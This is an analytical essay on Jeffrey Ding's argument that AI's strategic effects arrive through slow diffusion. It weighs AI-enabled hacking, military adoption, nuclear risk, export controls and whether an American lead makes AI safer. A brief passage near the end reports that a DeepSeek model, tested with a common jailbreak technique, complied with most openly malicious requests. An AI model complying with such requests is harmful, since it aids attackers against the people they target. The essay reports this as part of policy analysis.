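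The checking bottleneck may be harder to remove in other kinds of work. An agent can test software in minutes, but a scientist has to wait for cells to grow or follow patients over time. A country of geniuses could then have ideas faster than anyone could test them, which is close to what Ding told Docker.

Ordinary firms' progress in adopting AI is hard to measure, and Ding distrusts surveys of it. He told UBS that when 90 percent of businesses in a sector say they are "using AI", the figure is probably more misleading than informative. He prefers to track job advertisements and the number of tokens (the small units of text or other data that AI models process) that organisations pay for.

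If METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress is right, AI companies may be using better AI to speed up their work sooner than anyone else. They are unusually well placed to do this and aren't representative of the whole economy, but their experience suggests that the delay between better AI and faster work will vary by industry. Adoption will probably be fast in software and much slower where work involves physical equipment, patients or regulators. A country could therefore gain a large advantage in some industries within a few years but wait much longer for the economy-wide growth that Ding cares about.

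An accident could make the wait longer. Ding told UBS that safety concerns had slowed the spread of nuclear power, civil aviation and chemicals, and that a single high-profile AI failure could set adoption back by years, though it would not be a "death knell". Sytsma's model does not include such failures. A leader that rushed to deploy new systems could be especially vulnerable to them, because it would be using those systems before anyone had much experience with them, while a slower rival could learn from its mistakes.

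## Whether AI would give a sudden military advantage, and what follows for the AI race

Even if Ding is right that economies adopt AI slowly, he could be wrong about who wins the AI race if a single military capability decided it before AI had spread through the economy.

When people discuss AI giving a sudden military advantage, they usually have hacking in mind. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Ding described a scenario in which AI passes some threshold of skill in cyber operations, and the first country to have it automates its attacks and can "completely disable an adversary". He said that the best-informed US policymakers he meets raise this scenario more often than recursive self-improvement. A lead of a few months might be enough, if the country used it in time, so the scenario doesn't require a permanent lead in AI.

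Ding thinks people who believe this misunderstand how cyber operations work.

### What Stuxnet required

Ding's example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. He said that the most important systems are air-gapped, meaning they are not connected to outside networks, so attackers need to recruit someone with physical access. The Stuxnet attackers also had to build a replica of the Iranian site. He cited a finding by Rebecca Slayton, a scholar at Cornell University, that writing the software was a very small part of the cost.

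Slayton's summary, the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), supports most of this. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence, because the attackers had to learn how the Iranians controlled the pressure in their centrifuges. Engineers tend to pass on that kind of knowledge in person without writing it down, and even better hacking tools cannot steal knowledge that isn't stored on a computer.

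But Slayton also found that most of the costs on both sides were for skilled labour, including hackers and nuclear engineers. AI might do much of that work. A system that understood centrifuges as well as a nuclear engineer could perhaps deduce some of what the attackers had to learn by spying, although it would still need to know how the particular plant was set up. Slayton also warned against complacency, because a determined attacker may be willing to pay. A government that thought it could win permanently would presumably pay a lot.

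Stuxnet damaged one facility, but an attacker trying to disable a great power would have to succeed at many such sites at about the same time. Slayton concludes in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that attackers lose much of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure instead of information networks. Ding's reply therefore works well against the idea that AI could switch off a rival's weapons, but less well against the idea that it could cause chaos in ordinary networks, which are much easier to break into. Such chaos could do great harm without disarming the rival.

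### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

Ding also argues that both attackers and defenders will have AI. He told the podcast that, according to Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, the defender gains as both sides invest more resources, "in all of these future AI scenarios". In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) are much more cautious.

Their model concerns software flaws that attackers can exploit because the defender has not found them. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes *D*. On average, the attacker is left with this many usable flaws:

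*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With 100 flaws in the system, the formula gives these results:

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 90 | 10 | 81 |
| 10 | 90 | 1 |

When attackers and defenders search for software flaws equally well, better tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation "ambiguous". They think defenders would clearly win if their tools could find a large majority of the flaws faster than programmers added new ones. Defenders would also benefit if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws.

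The last two rows are a bigger problem for Ding's argument. People who worry about a breakaway do not expect the two sides to search equally well. In the model, a country with much better tools can exploit 81 of its rival's flaws, while the rival can exploit only one. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result about rising investment on both sides is not reassuring in that case.

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but in practice someone has to write a fix and everyone else has to install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag behind in technology, notes that the defender's advantage depends on companies investing in defence. Ding's own work gives him reason to expect trouble here, because a security fix has to spread from a few experts to a great many ordinary organisations, and he has argued for years that this kind of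 spread is slow.

In ChinAI, Ding also cited Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). Lohn considers it "probably not so useful" to ask which side has the advantage, and instead asks how AI might shift the balance. Ding can reasonably doubt that AI will favour attackers, but his sources don't show that it will favour defenders.

### Mythos and the PHP flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have been the first to use it and could have penetrated American infrastructure further. It quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

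Ding acknowledged in ChinAI that this had "some validity". Chinese regulations on software flaws might require a laboratory to share what it finds with the government, but it is unclear whom they cover, and Chinese researchers still disclose flaws to others. He also read the account by Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, as evidence that many of its systems were already "relatively hardened".

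That reading is generous, given how many bugs Firefox's developers fixed in their month with Mythos. An attacker who had the model first could have found many of those bugs while nobody was fixing them. Anthropic is right that it matters who gets such a model first, but a head start in finding browser bugs falls far short of the ability to disable a country.

In October, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. The Next Web reported that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). SC Media UK reported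 that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks.

This went better for the defenders than many had feared, which slightly supports Ding's argument. But those researchers reported the flaws they found, whereas a government preparing a surprise attack would secretly stockpile them. The episode is therefore a poor test of the scenario that worries US policymakers.

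### How quickly armed forces adopt new technology

Anthropic claims that when a model reaches a new level in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government that controls it can use it in the field "in weeks, not years". It adds that the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating unmanned vehicles. Ding checked the source for "weeks" and found a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shortened to weeks. He said that people have exaggerated AI's role in drones, and that armed forces must still solve many problems before they can use AI drones on a large scale.

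Ding's own evidence comes from electricity. In *Engines of Power* (2021; published in a journal in 2023), he and Dafoe found that armed forces took decades to make full use of it. Britain equipped its fleet with wireless telegraphy in 1900 but still had only a patchy global network in 1914. Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

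Ding summed up this research in ChinAI by saying that the main effects came through communication, transport and logistics, not eye-catching weapons. The paper gives weapons a larger part than his summary suggests, since by 1914 about half the British battle fleet could fire its guns together by electricity from a central position. But its most dramatic example is about communications. At the Battle of Tannenberg that year, the Russian army lacked the equipment and skill to encrypt its messages, so the Germans learned its marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

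Ding and Dafoe blame Russia's weak electrical industry. They compare electricity with submarines to rule out general backwardness as the explanation. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills and spread quickly. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them.

The submarine is a good example for Ding's critics. Ding and Dafoe contrast it with electricity, but they also note that it depended on electric batteries to stay under water. A general-purpose technology can therefore take half a century to transform armed forces and still produce one important weapon much sooner. For AI, the equivalent might be a small, expert hacking unit. Such a unit could start using a better model almost at once, so "weeks" is believable for finding software flaws. It is less believable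 for drone swarms, which need factories, trained operators and commanders who trust them.

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that they studied a single case and that AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as its autonomy. They still suggest that AI's main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

Adopting AI quickly could also be dangerous. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Ding traced military accidents, including the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, to the way armed forces acquire software, often with little input from the people who will use it. A military that put new AI into service within weeks would have even less time to get that input.

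Amodei wrote in 2025 that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses. Ding disagrees here too. In his working paper *The Best of Both Worlds?*, he measures how much each country's civilian and defence industries share research, know-how, infrastructure and investment, and finds China well behind the United States. If he is right, China would be slower than Amodei expects to turn a good model into military power, and the United States would be more likely than China to gain a sudden advantage.

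### Nuclear weapons

A country whose networks had collapsed could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, so an advantage is hardly decisive unless it works against those weapons too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised this with Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI*. Sheehan described the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as believing that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave it permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this, and said people who work on nuclear security "have a very hard time getting behind that idea".

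Their scepticism is understandable, because a government planning such an attack would be risking its own cities on a system it could never fully test. If even a few of the rival's missiles survived, it could lose those cities.

AI might threaten those missiles without any hacking, however. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, which found that Chinese military researchers fear American AI could help locate and strike their country's nuclear missiles. Ding's points about air gaps and human spies don't address this threat. The researchers may overestimate what the United States can do, but their fear can itself be dangerous. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that when attack looks easier than defence, countries feel more threatened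 and are more inclined to strike first.

### The arms-race comparison

Ding objects to the phrase "AI arms race" because it recalls the Cold War, when Americans worried about how many more missiles the Soviet Union had. He expects countries to build AI into many military systems and civilian industries, so there will be no separate stock of AI weapons to count. Michael Horowitz had made a similar point in *Artificial intelligence, international competition, and the balance of power* (2018), calling AI more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. Ding accepts that countries compete over AI but thinks of the competition as a "diffusion marathon".

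Ding's critics can give up the missile comparison without weakening their case much, because the threshold scenario is more like the race to build the first atomic bomb, where getting there first mattered most. Ding rejects that comparison too, but only because of his arguments about hacking, so his objection is only as strong as those arguments.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three beliefs became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would dominate for good. Officials in the Trump administration are more divided about AGI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning the race as having the world run on American technology. The administration calls this "diffusion", meaning the export of American products, whereas Ding is mainly interested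 in how widely a country uses AI at home.

It is less clear that China sees itself in the same race. Transformer points out that AI+, China's main plan for AI, does not mention AGI and is about using AI across industry. But Thompson cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which the founder of DeepSeek appears devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe.

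Ding also rejects as a false dichotomy Anthropic's claim that either democracies or authoritarian governments will set the rules for AI. He argues that China could keep pace in AI without spreading repression around the world, just as the internet failed to spread democracy. That is a fair reply to fears about Chinese exports, but Anthropic's main worry about repression is that AI could do the work of watching and punishing people, which authoritarian governments have always needed other people to do. Ding shares the concern about surveillance but has no specific answer to this argument, and he does not describe the other scenarios he considers more likely.

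### Export controls and time

Ding's view of US controls on chip exports depends on when AI will change the balance of power. The controls slow China's AI companies now, but they also encourage China to build its own advanced chips and rearrange its supply chains so that future controls will hurt less.

If AI changes the balance of power within two years, these drawbacks hardly matter, because China cannot build a leading chip industry in that time. If the change is ten or more years away, as Ding expects, China might have its own chips by then, and the United States would have used up its leverage too early. In CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025), a podcast from a Washington think tank, he advised the United States to concentrate on "running fast", mostly by training more AI engineers and helping smaller firms use AI, instead of restricting China.

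Anthropic disputes Ding's timetable and also the harm he expects from the controls. It says China's big chip programmes began years before the controls, and China still cannot mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips. If China stays that far behind, the controls will do less harm than Ding fears, even if his timetable is right.

Policy should depend on when AI affects national power, which may be well after AGI arrives. This makes the military question important, because if a country could turn AGI into a disabling attack within weeks, there would be almost no delay and Ding's extra decade would disappear. If it could not, even people who expect AGI in 2027 should take seriously his warning about the long-term drawbacks of the controls. Since nobody knows which is true, a government might reasonably keep the controls as insurance, and Ding's argument would still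 be a useful account of their drawbacks.

### Whether a large American lead would make AI safer

Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks Chinese laboratories are less careful. As of 2025, only three of the thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When US government testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. In Anthropic's view, a large American lead would allow time for caution and give the United States more influence over safety in China.

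Ding is "not convinced" that a large lead makes AI safer. He quotes a paper by Armstrong and colleagues, who modelled a race between AI teams that keep their progress private. They found that extra teams make the outcome worse when capability is low but better when it is high. The finding only weakly supports his doubt, because it concerns the number of competitors and he is discussing the size of one country's lead.

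There are better reasons to agree with him. American companies also race each other, and a two-year lead over China would not give Anthropic a two-year lead over OpenAI or Google. People in the industry have also used China as an argument against regulation even when American models were ahead, as they were in 2024. That year, according to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign against a California bill that would have required safety testing. The campaign warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

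Ding's work on nuclear weapons also raises doubts about whether a lead gives a country influence over a rival's safety. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines when the United States helped other countries prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions. It shared basic safety technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s but withheld more complex technology from China in the 1990s, when the United States was far ahead of China. Ding argues that scientists can share complex safety methods only if they cooperate closely enough to trust each other. He expects tighter chip controls to damage that kind of cooperation on AI, though he allows that the controls might still be worth it.
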